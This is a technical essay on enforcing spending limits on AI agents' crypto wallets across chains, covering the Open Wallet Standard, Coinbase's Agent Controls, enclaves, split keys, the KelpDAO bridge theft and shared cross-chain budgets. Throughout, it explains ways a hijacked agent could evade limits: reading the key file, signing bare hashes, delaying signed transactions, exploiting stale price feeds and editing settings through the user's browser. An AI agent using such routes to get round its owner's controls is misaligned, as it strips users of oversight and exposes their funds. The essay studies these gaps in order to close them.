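The Cosmos grant of 700 wrongly allows the second payment. Solana's recurring delegation wrongly allows the third, and a TON wallet funded with 700 allows all four. On NEAR, a function-call key for the token contract blocks even the first payment. A wallet developer would learn much more from a standard that included such tests than from a list of field names.

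Alqithami proposes a Transaction Intent Schema, a portable and unambiguous format in which a user or agent states the goal of a transaction. The schema would give every wallet the same text to start from, but each chain would still need code that can enforce that text.

### Fewer terms, or terms a chain may refuse

A policy for all these chains could include only what they can all enforce. For TON, Solana and Cosmos, that leaves a fixed sum that the owner can withdraw or revoke, and NEAR would still need a contract. Such a policy is simple and hard to misread, but it leaves out the recipient list on Cosmos and the daily reset on Solana, even when the agent uses only those chains.

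The wallet has to tell the user that the fixed sum is the only protection. For a sum of 700, it should state that until the user revokes the agent's access, the agent can spend it all at once, on anything. The user may then decide to fund 100 instead. If the agent has such a sum on several chains, the wallet should also show the total.

The other way is to write the full policy and let a chain reject parts of it. CAIP-25 similarly lets an application mark the chains and methods it requests as required or optional. Developers have moved away from marking them as required. WalletConnect's *CAIP-25 guidance* (2023) helped applications switch to leaving the required list empty, and MetaMask's older documentation recommends against using that list with its wallet.

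That makes sense for sessions but would be dangerous for spending limits. A wallet that refuses part of a session request gives the application less power, but a chain that doesn't enforce a term of the example policy gives the agent more, because every term is a restriction. Every limit should therefore be required by default. If a chain cannot enforce one, the wallet should decline to create the permission unless the user waives that limit or accepts a stricter substitute, such as 100 for the whole week on Cosmos.

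A signing service could apply the full policy on all four chains, but the user would have to trust it to enforce the terms that the chain itself does not.

Before the user agrees to a waiver, the wallet has to show what remains on that chain. For the example, it could offer these descriptions:

- On TON, the agent can send everything in its wallet to anyone until you revoke its access.
- On Solana, the agent can send up to 100 a day to anyone for seven days.
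- On Cosmos, the agent can pay this provider up to 700 within seven days, and may spend it all today.
- On NEAR, the agent cannot make these payments until you install a contract that enforces your limits.

Most people are more likely to notice a problem if the wallet shows the largest possible loss and who could receive the money than if it shows "recipient restrictions are unsupported", from which they would learn little. The wallet should show the possible loss and recipients again whenever a later change, such as an upgrade to Solana's program, alters what the chain enforces.

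## Limits checked before signing: the Open Wallet Standard and Coinbase's Agent Controls

Cosmos cannot reset a grant every day, and TON gives an agent's wallet no list of allowed recipients, but both chains require a valid signature to move money. A user can therefore enforce the missing limits before signing, by giving the key to a signer, which is a program or company that refuses to sign anything that breaks the user's policy. One signer can apply the same policy to every chain whose signatures it can produce.

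The Open Wallet Standard puts the signer on the user's computer, while Coinbase's Agent Controls run on the company's servers. Most of their strengths and weaknesses follow from that difference.

### What the Open Wallet Standard checks

MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, released the Open Wallet Standard as open-source software on 23 March 2026. According to The Paypers (2026), agent developers had often left private keys unencrypted in configuration files, and one agent could not use a wallet made for another. The standard instead stores keys in an encrypted vault on the user's machine. Its seven sub-specifications, which developers can adopt separately, cover storage, signing, policies, agent access, key isolation, wallet life cycle and supported chains.

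When the Open Wallet Standard launched, a new wallet came with accounts for eight families of blockchains: Ethereum and its compatible chains, Solana, Bitcoin, Cosmos, Tron, TON, Filecoin and Sui. By August, the standard's *ows-lib 1.4.2* listed twelve families, including NEAR.

To let an agent use a wallet, the owner creates an access token and attaches policies to it. The Open Wallet Standard's *key_ops.rs*, part of the project's reference code from April 2026, handles a request in this order:

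1. It looks up the token and checks that the token has not expired and covers the wallet.
2. It tests the request against every attached policy, and one refusal ends the process.
3. It decrypts the wallet's secret and derives the signing key.
4. It signs the transaction and returns the signature.

The Open Wallet Standard's *ows-lib 1.3.1* refuses a request when a policy check hits an error, including when a custom check crashes or takes longer than five seconds. But if the owner attaches no policy, the code allows every request. The first example in the project's README creates a wallet called "agent-treasury" and signs with it using neither a passphrase nor a token. Policies apply only to tokens, so a developer who copies the example would apparently get an agent without limits.

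The Open Wallet Standard's reference code, *ows-core 1.4.0* from June, has three built-in rules: a list of allowed chains, an expiry time, and a list of contracts for typed data (structured messages that some contracts accept in place of a transaction, for instance to approve a withdrawal). It has no built-in rule for spending limits, although The Paypers and The Defiant both reported that the standard enforces them. To set a cap of 100 USDC a day, for example, the owner has to supply a separate program, which the signer runs before each signature.

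Writing that program is harder than it looks. The signer passes it a field called `daily_total`, and the obvious test is

`daily_total` + amount ≤ 100

In the April code, `daily_total` is always zero, so the test allows any number of payments of 60. The recipient and amount fields are empty. The program therefore has to decode the raw transaction and keep its own total. Even if the signer filled in those fields, the program would still have to decode stablecoin payments, because the real recipient and amount of a USDC payment on Ethereum are in the call data, and every other family of chains has its own format.

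The chain rule also seems weaker than its name suggests. In the April code, it checks the chain the agent names in its request, but the signing function doesn't compare this with the chain number inside the transaction. One of the project's tests successfully requests a signature on Base for 32 zero bytes, which are not a transaction. An agent restricted to Base could therefore probably name Base and get a signature for a transaction built for Ethereum, where the same key controls the same address.

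By June, the Open Wallet Standard's *Module key_ops* also listed a function that signs a bare hash, a 32-byte fingerprint of some data. On Ethereum, signing a transaction's hash is the same as signing the transaction, but nobody can work out the recipient or amount from the hash. A custom program has to refuse such requests, or the agent can use them to avoid every limit on amounts. IPTF, an Ethereum project that publishes designs for institutions, advises against any interface that signs arbitrary bytes.

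### A key within the agent's reach

Checking the policy first keeps the wallet's secret encrypted when a request fails, but it does not keep the secret from the agent. When the owner creates a token, the software makes another encrypted copy of the secret, which the token can unlock. According to the Open Wallet Standard's *api_key.rs*, this copy goes into a file in the owner's home directory. The agent already has the token, so if it can read that file, it can decrypt the secret without asking the signer. One of the project's tests does this and recovers the whole recovery phrase, which controls the wallet on every supported chain.

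The README that the Open Wallet Standard project published in late March describes signing as "in-process" and key isolation as optional guidance. With in-process signing, the software decrypts the key in the memory of the program that requested the signature, which may be the agent's own program. The software wipes the key afterwards, but an agent that can run code in that program could read it first. By contrast, an early package description of the standard mentioned an "isolated signing process", and The Paypers reported that the agent's process can never access the key.

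The policy check is therefore a guardrail for an agent that can only call a fixed set of wallet functions, but a coding agent with access to the user's files could bypass it. An owner can prevent this by running the signer on another machine, or under another user account, so that the agent holds the token but cannot read the file. If the agent has already copied the file, the owner has to move the funds to a new wallet, because the copy still contains the secret after the token is revoked.

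Another developer could write a safer implementation, and the project has continued to release new versions. Adoption of the standard is harder to judge. MoonPay (2026) names 20 contributing organisations, including PayPal, Circle and the Ethereum Foundation, but contributing to a standard does not commit a company to using it. The Defiant expected the standard's success to depend on whether competing agent frameworks adopted it. Independent wallets that can open each other's vaults and enforce each other's policies would be much better evidence of adoption than a list of contributors.

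The README mentions no outside audit. ClawHub's *OWS*, an automated review of an add-on that connects agents to these wallets, warns that the add-on lets agents sign and pay without confirmation for each transaction. It sensibly recommends a dedicated wallet with a low balance. It also tells users to configure spending limits, which they can do only by adding their own program. The review covers the add-on, not the standard's own code.

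### Coinbase's limits on trading

Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, lets a customer's AI agent trade and make payments through the exchange. Coinbase compared it to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account. The comparison fits if the customer limits the agent to an isolated portfolio, because the agent then cannot touch the customer's other holdings. But customers can also let the agent use their main account.

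Coinbase has since added Agent Controls. The Paypers describes three that are available:

- A maximum trade size, in dollars, applies to each order.
- A 24-hour volume limit blocks any trade that would take the agent's total above it.
- Auto-stop prevents further trades once the portfolio has fallen by a chosen percentage, until the user turns trading back on.

Coinbase also plans to let users choose which kinds of products an agent may trade, such as shares but not derivatives. Users change the settings through their own login, which requires a password and a second factor.

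The volume limit caps trading but not losses. With a daily limit of $1,000, the agent could spend the full amount on a token that then collapses. If sales also count toward the limit, the agent cannot sell until the next day. Auto-stop does not cap losses either, because it halts trading without selling what the agent holds. With a threshold of 5%, an agent that has put a $10,000 portfolio into ether stops trading when the portfolio falls to about $9,500. If the price of ether then falls by another 20%, the portfolio is worth about $7,600.

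Payments may be a larger gap. The Paypers lists no limit on recipients or on the amount an agent can pay out. In The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade*, a Coinbase representative said that users would be able to set transaction and withdrawal limits, but the three controls all concern trades. A bad trade on a busy market usually loses a fraction of its value, whereas a payment to an attacker loses the full amount. Until Coinbase offers a limit on payments, a small isolated portfolio protects the customer better than any of the three controls.

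### Who must be trusted, and for what

| | Open Wallet Standard | Coinbase's Agent Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the user trusts | The authors of the code, and all other software that can read the user's files | Coinbase's software and staff, and its ability to return the assets |
| An attacker takes over the user's computer | The attacker can take the whole wallet, on every chain | The attacker can trade within the limits, and may be able to raise them |
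| The check contains a mistake | Anyone can find it in the code | Outsiders may notice only when a forbidden order goes through |
| The agent obtains another key | The policy does not apply | The limits do not apply |

On a compromised computer, Coinbase's controls protect the user better than the Open Wallet Standard does, but only if the attacker cannot change the settings. A second factor at login does not help much if the user is already logged in. An agent that operates the user's browser could also open the settings page, so the claim that agents cannot change their own permissions holds only if they are kept out of that browser. Coinbase could prevent this by asking for a new confirmation on another device whenever a user raises a limit.

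Users of the Open Wallet Standard are less exposed to a company's mistakes in one respect, because they can inspect the check and run it without anyone's cooperation. However, few of them will read the code, and they have no company to complain to. Coinbase's staff can correct an error for all customers at once, but according to The Paypers, the company says users bear the risk of their agents' transactions.

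As the Sepolia incident showed, limits on one account do not bind an agent that finds the key to another. With the Open Wallet Standard, an agent may also be able to bypass the limits on a single account. The software can import a wallet from MetaMask, but the original recovery phrase still works in MetaMask. An agent that finds this phrase in an old backup can spend the same money without any policy check. It is safer to create a new wallet for the agent and fund it.

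### Checking the signer from outside

Coinbase's customers have to trust what Coinbase says its servers do. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can replace part of that trust with evidence. An enclave is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Polygon, which offers developers a wallet service built on enclaves, says that even a program with full administrator rights on the host computer cannot read the enclave's memory.

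Remote attestation lets an outsider check what is running inside:

1. The wallet company publishes the source code of its signing program in a form that anyone can compile into an identical copy.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs a report containing it.
3. The outsider checks the hardware maker's signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program.
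4. If the report also contains a public key generated by the program, the outsider can link that key to the program.

Polygon publishes its fingerprint and sends an attestation with every response. Turnkey's *8 reasons the AI governance toolstack is being built onchain* describes a service that checks policies and signs inside enclaves on AWS, Amazon's cloud. According to AWS, Turnkey's system decrypts private keys only inside the enclave, when it uses them. The service refuses almost every action unless a policy allows it, which is a safer default than the Open Wallet Standard's. It can also read the function and arguments of a contract call, and withhold a signature until a person approves.

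Turnkey claims that a wallet cannot sign outside its policy. Attestation alone does not prove this, because the fingerprint identifies the program, and the policy is usually data that the operator loads later. A program with a cap of 100 USDC has the same fingerprint as the same program with a cap of a million. IPTF's design records a hash of the active policy in a registry so that an outsider can detect a change.

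The operator may also be able to reset the running total. Suppose the enclave has signed for 100 USDC by noon, and the operator then restores its saved data from that morning. The program is unchanged and the attestation is still valid, but the total is back to zero, so the enclave will sign for another 100. With *k* restorations, the agent can spend 100 × (*k* + 1) in a day. IPTF therefore calls for rollback protection, with a record of the current state kept outside the enclave.

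An attestation cannot show that nobody kept a copy of a key the owner imported, so the enclave should generate the key itself. It also cannot show that the program reads transactions correctly; auditors have to check that. IPTF warns that attackers may extract keys by observing the processor's behaviour, or forge attestations after compromising its firmware. Amazon both runs the computers that host its enclaves and vouches for their hardware.

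IPTF considers a single operator's enclave insufficient for ordinary users' keys because users cannot independently check the enclave and the operator can stop signing at any time. IPTF wants several operators to share control and publish their enclaves' fingerprints. Polygon's practice shows that publishing the fingerprints is feasible.

Attestation would add less to Coinbase's controls, because Coinbase holds the customers' assets. Even if an enclave checked every order, Coinbase could move the assets without using the enclave.

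### Splitting the key

Several parties can share control if none of them has the whole key. In the simplest version, the agent holds a number *k*₁, the party that checks the policy holds *k*₂, and the signing key is

*k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂ (mod *q*)

where *q* is a large fixed number and "mod *q*" means the remainder after division by it. If the parties choose their shares at random, either share alone reveals nothing about *k*.

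They can sign without ever adding the shares together. Solana, TON and NEAR use a type of signature whose main component is

*s* = *r* + *e* × *k* (mod *q*)

where *r* is a secret random number used only once and *e* is a number that anyone can calculate from the transaction and some public values. Each party picks its own random number and computes its part:

*s*₁ = *r*₁ + *e* × *k*₁ and *s*₂ = *r*₂ + *e* × *k*₂

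The sum of the two parts is a valid signature for the combined key, with *r* = *r*₁ + *r*₂. Practical protocols add steps that stop either party from cheating when it chooses its random number. Ordinary accounts on Ethereum and Bitcoin use a formula that does not simply add the secrets, so joint signing there takes a more complicated calculation.

The agent now cannot sign alone. If it proposes a payment of 400 USDC under a cap of 100, the other party withholds *s*₂ and there is no signature. The other party cannot steal the money either, because it lacks *k*₁, whereas a company that holds the whole key could. Privy, another wallet provider, splits each key into two encrypted shares but reassembles the key inside an enclave to sign, so its users still depend on the enclave at that moment.

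If signing requires both shares, losing either one freezes the funds. Many users will therefore want a third share as a backup, with any two of the three enough to sign. But an agent that finds the backup holds two shares and can skip the policy check, so the backup has to stay off the agent's computer, for instance on a hardware device.

Splitting a key also fails if someone can get the system to reassemble it. Silence Laboratories, which sells a policy engine for split signing authority, therefore applies policies to exporting the key and changing how many parties must sign, as well as to payments. Without such rules, an agent limited to 100 USDC a day could get around the limit by requesting the key itself. As with voting agents that share one AI model, adding parties does not help if they all run the same faulty check.

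### Limits before signing and limits on the chain

A signer can enforce the data-payment policy without changes to the chains or a new contract for each one. On NEAR, for example, the signer can hold the full-access key that stablecoin payments require and use it only for those payments. A signer can also keep a company's list of suppliers private, whereas an attacker can read a limit set on a public chain and learn how much a stolen session key is worth.

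A signer that supports many chains can enforce a single limit across them only if it adds up the spending itself. Circle has users set the rules of its agent wallets separately for each blockchain. To change an existing list of recipients, a user resets the wallet's rules on that chain and then applies them again. It would be prudent to stop the agent between these two steps.

A signer also checks the policy before the payment is sent, whereas a smart account checks it when the chain executes the payment. Suppose the agent obtains a signature for 100 USDC on each of seven days but sends none of the transactions until the seventh day. Every request was within the daily cap, yet 700 USDC leaves the account in one day. An ordinary signed Ethereum transaction has no expiry date, so the agent could even send it after its permission had ended. The signer can reduce this risk by submitting each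 transaction itself immediately, without first giving the agent the signature.

The main drawback of checking before signing is that the policy is not recorded on the ledger. The user may not mind, because they can check the signer's settings and logs, but a lender or business partner cannot tell from the ledger whether the agent was ever under a limit. Gong argues that once agents can move assets, market participants need to know which mandate constrained them. A smart account's rules are public, so outsiders can learn part of this without anyone's cooperation, though they cannot see off-chain delegations that the agent has not yet used.

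An account with real money in it is best protected when the chain enforces a simple limit that holds even if the signer fails, and the signer enforces more detailed rules. On TON, the user could deposit 700 in the agent's wallet and have a signer hold the operator key, with rules for the recipient and the daily amount. While the signer works, a hijacked agent can pay only the data provider, and no more than 100 a day if the signer submits the transactions itself. If the signer fails completely, the user loses the 700 but nothing from their main wallet.

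## The KelpDAO loss and the problem of one limit over many chains

A signer can add up an agent's payments across all chains because every payment passes through it. Without a signer, the chains have to exchange messages to enforce one limit together, and the limit is only as reliable as the verifiers that confirm those messages.

On 18 April 2026, thieves took tokens worth about $292 million from a bridge run by KelpDAO after a verifier confirmed a message about a transfer that had never taken place. Nobody has found evidence that an AI agent took part, but an agent's spending limit could fail in the same way if it relied on the same kind of message.

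### How a message that nobody sent released the tokens

KelpDAO takes deposits of ether, stakes them (locks them up to help secure Ethereum, for a reward) and gives depositors a token called rsETH. To let people use rsETH on other blockchains, Kelp's bridge locks the original tokens in an escrow contract on Ethereum and issues the same number of copies on the other chains. When someone sends copies back from one of these chains, such as Unichain, the bridge destroys them there and sends Ethereum a message to release the originals.

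The messages travel through a system built by the company LayerZero, which lets each application choose its own verifiers and decide how many of them must agree. Kelp's route from Unichain to Ethereum required only one, and LayerZero ran it. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), which draws on investigations by the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, attributes the attack to North Korean hackers and describes how it worked:

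1. On 6 March, the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code, which gave them the developer's login credentials.
2. They used the credentials to reach the nodes that told the verifier what had happened on Unichain. They altered two of these nodes so that they gave the verifier false answers but gave LayerZero's monitoring tools correct ones.
3. On 18 April, they flooded an outside provider's nodes with traffic. The verifier then fell back on the two altered nodes.
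4. The altered nodes reported a transfer of 116,500 rsETH. The verifier signed a confirmation, and the escrow contract released the tokens.

The two nodes ran in separate regions, but an attacker could reach both with the same developer's credentials, so the second node gave no protection against this attack.

The bridge numbers its messages, and Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) shows that Ethereum accepted message 308 when Unichain had sent only 307. Anyone comparing the two ledgers could have seen the discrepancy, but the contract on Ethereum had no access to Unichain's count. The escrow fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223.

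The verifier also confirmed message 309, for another 40,000 rsETH, but Kelp had frozen the receiving address by then. yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* that Kelp counts two further forged transactions, together worth more than $100 million. At that day's price, 40,000 rsETH was worth about $100 million, so Kelp may have counted two attempts to move the same tokens.

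Aave, a lending service, published its report because the thieves had used the service to turn the rsETH into tokens that were easier to sell. They deposited 89,567 rsETH as collateral and borrowed ether and related tokens worth about $193 million. Aave began to freeze rsETH about 85 minutes after the theft, which prevented new loans but left the existing ones in place. Aave's *AL Development Update* (2026) reports that a recovery effort liquidated the thieves' positions in May.

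All the contracts ran as coded. OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits smart contracts, points to the setup around the bridge as the source of the failure. The attackers did not steal the verifier's signing keys, so the signature on the false message was genuine. An audit of only the code and the signatures would have found nothing wrong.

### Who chose a single verifier

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp for relying on one verifier against LayerZero's advice. Kelp replied in May that the single-verifier setup was LayerZero's default. It cited public data showing that about 47% of the 2,665 active contracts on LayerZero required only one verifier, and it published screenshots in which an alleged LayerZero employee approved the setup.

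The 47% figure is a share of contracts, not of money. It shows that Kelp's choice was common, but not what LayerZero recommended. On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) conceded that it had been wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions.

LayerZero's full report, published ten days later, added that Kelp had once required two verifiers and then lowered the number to one. In September, Kelp's parent company sued LayerZero in British Columbia. The company alleges, according to The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero, claims it endorsed setup* (2026), that LayerZero told it in February 2024 there was "no problem" with the default, and in March directed it to copy another bridge that used a single verifier. LayerZero's co-founder Bryan Pellegrino calls the claim meritless.

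Both versions could be true, because Kelp may have lowered the number on LayerZero's advice. The bridge's settings are stored in contracts on Ethereum, so the ledger can show which address changed them and when, but not who recommended the change. As with the Grok transfer, that information is in private messages and chat logs.

LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any route on which it is the only required verifier, and it checks several independent nodes before it signs. LayerZero is also raising its default to five verifiers where five are available, and at least three elsewhere. Kelp has begun moving rsETH to a competing messaging system from Chainlink. An application can still rely on a single verifier from another company, because LayerZero's contracts enforce whatever number the application sets.

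### What more verifiers can and cannot do

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of fooling each verifier in a given year. If the two chances are independent, the chance of fooling both is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If both verifiers read Unichain through the same provider's nodes, that chance rises towards 1%. To judge how safe a route is, a user therefore has to find out where its verifiers get their information, which the number of signatures does not reveal.

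Each extra verifier also makes the route less reliable. If five verifiers must all sign and each is offline 0.1% of the time, messages stop for about 0.5% of the time, or seven minutes a day. That delay is tolerable for most payments but worse for an order to cut off a hijacked agent.

Other kinds of verifier don't depend on what a node reports. A program on the receiving chain can check a cryptographic proof that the sending chain recorded the message. If the program was sound, this check would have exposed message 308. Such proofs take more computation to check, and not every pair of chains supports them. A bridge can also hold each message for a challenge period. This would have given people comparing the two ledgers time to object to message 308, but honest users have to wait just as long.

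The escrow contract could also have limited the damage by itself. One message released 99.8% of the contract's holdings. With a cap of 5,000 rsETH an hour, the thieves would have got about $12.5 million in the first hour, and Kelp could have frozen the rest. The cap would have worked even though the verifier was wrong, because the contract needs only its own records to enforce it. Any account that acts on instructions from another chain needs a limit of this kind.

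### Why no chain can keep a shared budget alone

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $1,000 a day in total across four chains, and the agent tries to spend $1,000 on the first. If it has spent nothing on the other three that day, the payment is within the budget. If it has already spent $1,000 on the second chain, the account on the first chain should block the payment. The first chain's ledger is identical in both cases, so the account's code has to produce the same result in both.

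The general result follows in a few lines. Let *L*ᵢ be the most that chain *i* allows the agent to spend before it hears from the others. The agent can use up every one of these limits before any message arrives, so the budget is safe only if

*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ ≤ *B*

But the user also wants the agent to be able to spend the whole budget on any one chain, which requires *L*ᵢ = *B* on every chain. The limits then add up to *nB*, which is more than *B* whenever there is more than one chain.

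If each of the four chains allows the full $1,000, a hijacked agent can spend $4,000. With fixed shares of $250, it can spend at most $1,000 in total, but a $400 purchase fails even if the agent has bought nothing else that day. Uneven shares help only if the user knows in advance which chains the large purchases will be on. With $700 on one chain and $100 on each of the others, the $400 purchase succeeds only on the first chain.

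A single party or contract has to determine which payment came first, even if each chain checks the others' records before accepting a payment. Otherwise, two chains could each accept $1,000 after checks that showed no spending on the other.

### Three ways to keep the count

The first possibility is a contract on a *home chain*, say Ethereum, that approves every payment. To spend $400 on Arbitrum, the agent sends a request to the contract. If the day's total would stay within $1,000, the contract adds the $400 to it and sends an approval to Arbitrum. The account there pays only when it receives the approval. Each approval has to specify one account, one chain, an amount and a serial number, or the agent could use it twice.

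This is slow, because the approval should wait for finality on Ethereum, which takes about 16 minutes on average. It also leaves the count too high if the payment fails on Arbitrum. The contract can correct the count only after a message from Arbitrum confirms the failure, and a forged message would let the agent spend the same $400 of its limit again.

An *off-chain co-signer*, whose signature every payment needs, can keep the same count in an ordinary database and answer in well under a second. It should add each payment to the total when it signs. If it waited for the payment to appear on a ledger, the agent could meanwhile collect several signatures for the same $1,000.

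A co-signer avoids the particular weakness behind the KelpDAO theft. LayerZero's verifier had to query nodes to find out what had happened on Unichain, whereas a co-signer has its own record of what it has signed. It needs information from a chain only to subtract a failed payment from the total. It can take its time to check that information carefully, because a total that is too high inconveniences the user but doesn't lose them any money.

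With *expiring portions*, the home chain lends part of the budget to each chain in advance, and the agent can spend that part there immediately. Let *S* be the amount that the home chain knows the agent has spent, and *p*ᵢ the portion it has lent to chain *i*. The home chain may lend more only while

*S* + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≤ *B*

Even if the agent spends every portion before any report arrives, the total cannot exceed *B*. Databases spread over several sites use the same method, for instance to stop two branches of a shop from both selling the last item.

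Suppose the home chain lends $150 to each of the four chains and keeps $400 back.

| Event | Spent | Lent out | Kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 0 | 600 | 400 |
| The agent needs $400 on the first chain, so the home chain lends it another $250 | 0 | 850 | 150 |
| The first chain reports that the agent has spent the $400 | 400 | 450 | 150 |
| The second chain's portion expires, and it reports that the agent spent $30 | 430 | 300 | 270 |

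The $400 purchase goes through after one message, and the agent can make purchases of up to $150 without waiting. Until the second chain's report arrives, the home chain has to count the full $150 as lent, because the agent may have spent $30 or all of it. The expiry makes the report final, since the agent can't spend from that portion afterwards.

Larger portions let the agent make more payments immediately but leave less for an unexpected purchase on another chain. If the home chain lends out $250 four times, nothing remains, and the limit is again split into fixed shares.

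| | Home chain | Off-chain co-signer | Expiring portions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Finality and delivery for each payment | Usually under a second | None within a portion; finality and delivery to enlarge it |
| Trust | The verifier on each route | The co-signer and its database | The verifier on each route |
| If the service or messages stop | The agent cannot pay on the other chains | The agent cannot pay anywhere | The agent can pay until its portions run out or expire |
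| If an attacker controls the trusted party | Forged approvals can release money on any chain | A hijacked agent can get any payment signed | Forged loans or reports can enlarge the budget |

The co-signer is probably the best choice for a user with a modest budget. It is fast, it can make the whole $1,000 available on any chain, and the user probably needs a signing service anyway. Dividing the budget into portions suits an agent that makes many small payments and has to keep working when a service fails.

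Under all three methods, each account should have a fixed daily cap *C* that no message or co-signer can raise. If everything else fails, the agent can spend at most *nC* a day across *n* chains. With *C* = $400 on four chains, the agent can still make the $400 purchase on any of them, and the user's overall limit rises from $1,000 to $1,600 if the shared count fails.

### What an agent can spend after the user revokes its access

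Revocation has the same problem in reverse. The user decides once, but the decision takes effect at a different time on each chain. Suppose the agent has *a*ᵢ dollars of its allowance left on chain *i*, can spend at most *v*ᵢ dollars a minute there, and keeps its access for *d*ᵢ minutes after the user's decision. It can spend no more than *v*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ in that time and no more than *a*ᵢ in any case. The most the user can lose on all chains is therefore

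min(*a*₁, *v*₁*d*₁) + min(*a*₂, *v*₂*d*₂) + … + min(*a*ₙ, *v*ₙ*d*ₙ)

With $250 left on each of four chains and $50 a minute spent on each, delays of 0.2, 1, 3 and 15 minutes give:

| Delay in minutes | Rate × delay | Allowance left | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10 | $250 | $10 |
| 1 | $50 | $250 | $50 |
| 3 | $150 | $250 | $150 |
| 15 | $750 | $250 | $250 |
| Total | | | $460 |

More than half of the loss occurs on the slowest chain. Cutting its delay from 15 minutes to six would not reduce the loss, because the agent needs only five minutes to spend $250. Cutting its allowance to $50 would reduce the total loss to $260. A user who spreads a budget over several chains should therefore keep less on the slow ones.

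The accounts must enforce the limit of $50 a minute. If that is only the agent's usual pace, a hijacked agent can spend the $250 on each chain in one transaction, and the user may lose the full $1,000. The calculation also leaves out anything spent before the user decides to revoke. If the hijacked agent spends at this rate for five minutes before anyone notices, it will have used up all four allowances.

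An owner whose key works on every chain can avoid the bridge by sending a revocation directly to each account. This takes four transactions and a small fee in each chain's currency, but it needs no verifier, and each revocation takes effect as soon as its chain processes it. A wallet could send all four when the user presses one button and show which chains have confirmed.

A revocation that has to go through a bridge needs fewer checks than an approval, because narrowing a permission is safer than widening one. An approval might require all five verifiers, but one of the five should be enough for a revocation, so that a hijacked agent can still be stopped if the other four fail. The account can also act on a revocation before it is final.

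Expiry protects the user when no message gets through. When the bridge is working normally, though, expiry cannot stop the agent much sooner than a revocation message would. If messages take 15 minutes and each portion lasts two minutes, the home chain has to send each new portion at least 15 minutes before the agent needs it. When the user revokes the agent's access, some portions are already in transit and will arrive before the revocation does.

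### Different finality, clocks and prices

Finality differs from chain to chain, so LayerZero advises applications to set a separate verifier waiting time for each chain, long enough that a reversal is nearly impossible.

A reversal on the home chain is a particular problem for a shared budget because it can erase the record of money already spent. Suppose Ethereum records $400 as spent, Arbitrum makes the payment based on an early approval, and Ethereum then drops the block containing the record. The $400 has left the account on Arbitrum, but the home chain's total is back to zero, so the agent can get another $1,000. A message that lets the agent spend more should therefore wait for finality. Longer waits would not have prevented the KelpDAO theft, because the altered nodes could report that an invented transfer had all the confirmations it needed.

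A smart account reads the time from its own chain's blocks, so two chains can disagree about when a portion of the budget expires. Suppose a $150 portion on one chain expires at noon, and that chain's clock is three minutes behind the home chain's. When the home chain's clock reaches noon, it takes the portion back and lends it to another chain. The agent can still spend the original $150 for three more minutes, so its total spending could exceed the budget by up to $150. The home chain can avoid this by waiting for a final report that the portion has closed. Waiting for a fixed safety margin after expiry also works, but only if the clocks cannot differ by more than that margin.

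The word "day" causes a similar problem. If one account resets its limit at midnight by its own clock and another resets 24 hours after the agent's first payment, no single daily total applies to both. The permission should give the exact start and end times of each period, so every chain counts a given payment toward the same day.

A dollar limit such as Bankr's depends on token prices, and each chain may have its own price feed. Suppose ether has risen to $2,000 but the feed on one chain still shows $1,600. An agent with a $1,000 limit can spend 1,000 / 1,600 = 0.625 ether on that chain, which is worth $1,250. A hijacked agent can look for the chain with the most outdated feed and spend the whole budget there.

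The home chain can prevent this by converting the budget once and lending each portion in units of a token. It might lend 0.075 ether for a portion of $150. The receiving chain then needs no price feed. The portion's value in dollars still moves with the market until it expires, so portions that expire sooner are better for volatile tokens.

A feed can also be wrong because a bridge has failed. Two days after the theft, Aave warned that the feed for rsETH might continue to show the old rate. It calculated that if only holders outside Ethereum bore the losses, their tokens would have 26.46% of their backing. An agent that spent $250 on rsETH on Arbitrum at the old rate would have received tokens backed by about $66, and a check against the feed would have accepted the trade. In that scenario, rsETH on Ethereum would have kept its full value, so a policy that permits "rsETH" also has to specify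 the chain.

### What the message and intent standards cover

ERC-7786, first drafted in 2024, gives contracts a common way to send and receive cross-chain messages. The sender passes a recipient and some data to a gateway, the contract that connects an application to a messaging system. A second gateway on the other chain delivers the data and the sender's address. A developer who wants to change messaging systems, as Kelp did, has less code to rewrite.

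The draft requires that a message arrive only if somebody sent it, and only once. Message 308 would have broken that rule, but the receiving contract could not have detected this, because its only information about the message comes from the gateway. The standard lets each messaging system set how many verifiers must agree and how long they wait. Senders can attach extra requirements, called attributes, and a gateway must reject any message with an attribute it doesn't support. An attribute would be a natural way to require three independent verifiers, but developers would first have to agree on what it means.

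ERC-7281, a draft standard for tokens that exist on several chains, comes closer to a guardrail. It lets a token's issuer limit how many tokens each bridge may create or destroy, and the limits refill over time. This caps the issuer's loss from a flaw in one bridge. But each limit applies to all of a bridge's users combined, so it does not restrict what one agent may do with one user's account.

ERC-7683, which developers from the exchange company Uniswap and the bridge company Across first drafted in 2024, covers cross-chain intents. In an intent, the user states the result they want and leaves it to somebody else to bring it about. For a $400 purchase on Arbitrum, the steps would be:

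1. The agent signs an order, and the user's account on Ethereum puts, say, $402 into a settlement contract.
2. A *filler*, a trader who competes for such orders, pays the seller $400 on Arbitrum from its own funds.
3. A verifier confirms to Ethereum that the seller has received the money.
4. The settlement contract pays the filler the $402.

The draft standardizes the outline of the order, including the user, the two deadlines and the functions that open and fill it. Each application defines the rest of the order's data and chooses its own verifier. Fillers can therefore handle orders from many applications with similar code, but they have to judge for themselves how safe each settlement contract is.

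One of its field names could easily mislead a developer writing a spending limit. When a settlement contract translates an order into the common format, `maxSpent` lists the most the filler will send, and `minReceived` lists the least the filler must receive. A developer who reads `maxSpent` as the user's maximum would check the daily budget against the $400 that the seller receives and overlook what the user pays. With a $2 fee the difference is small, but a hijacked agent could offer a filler $900 to deliver $400.

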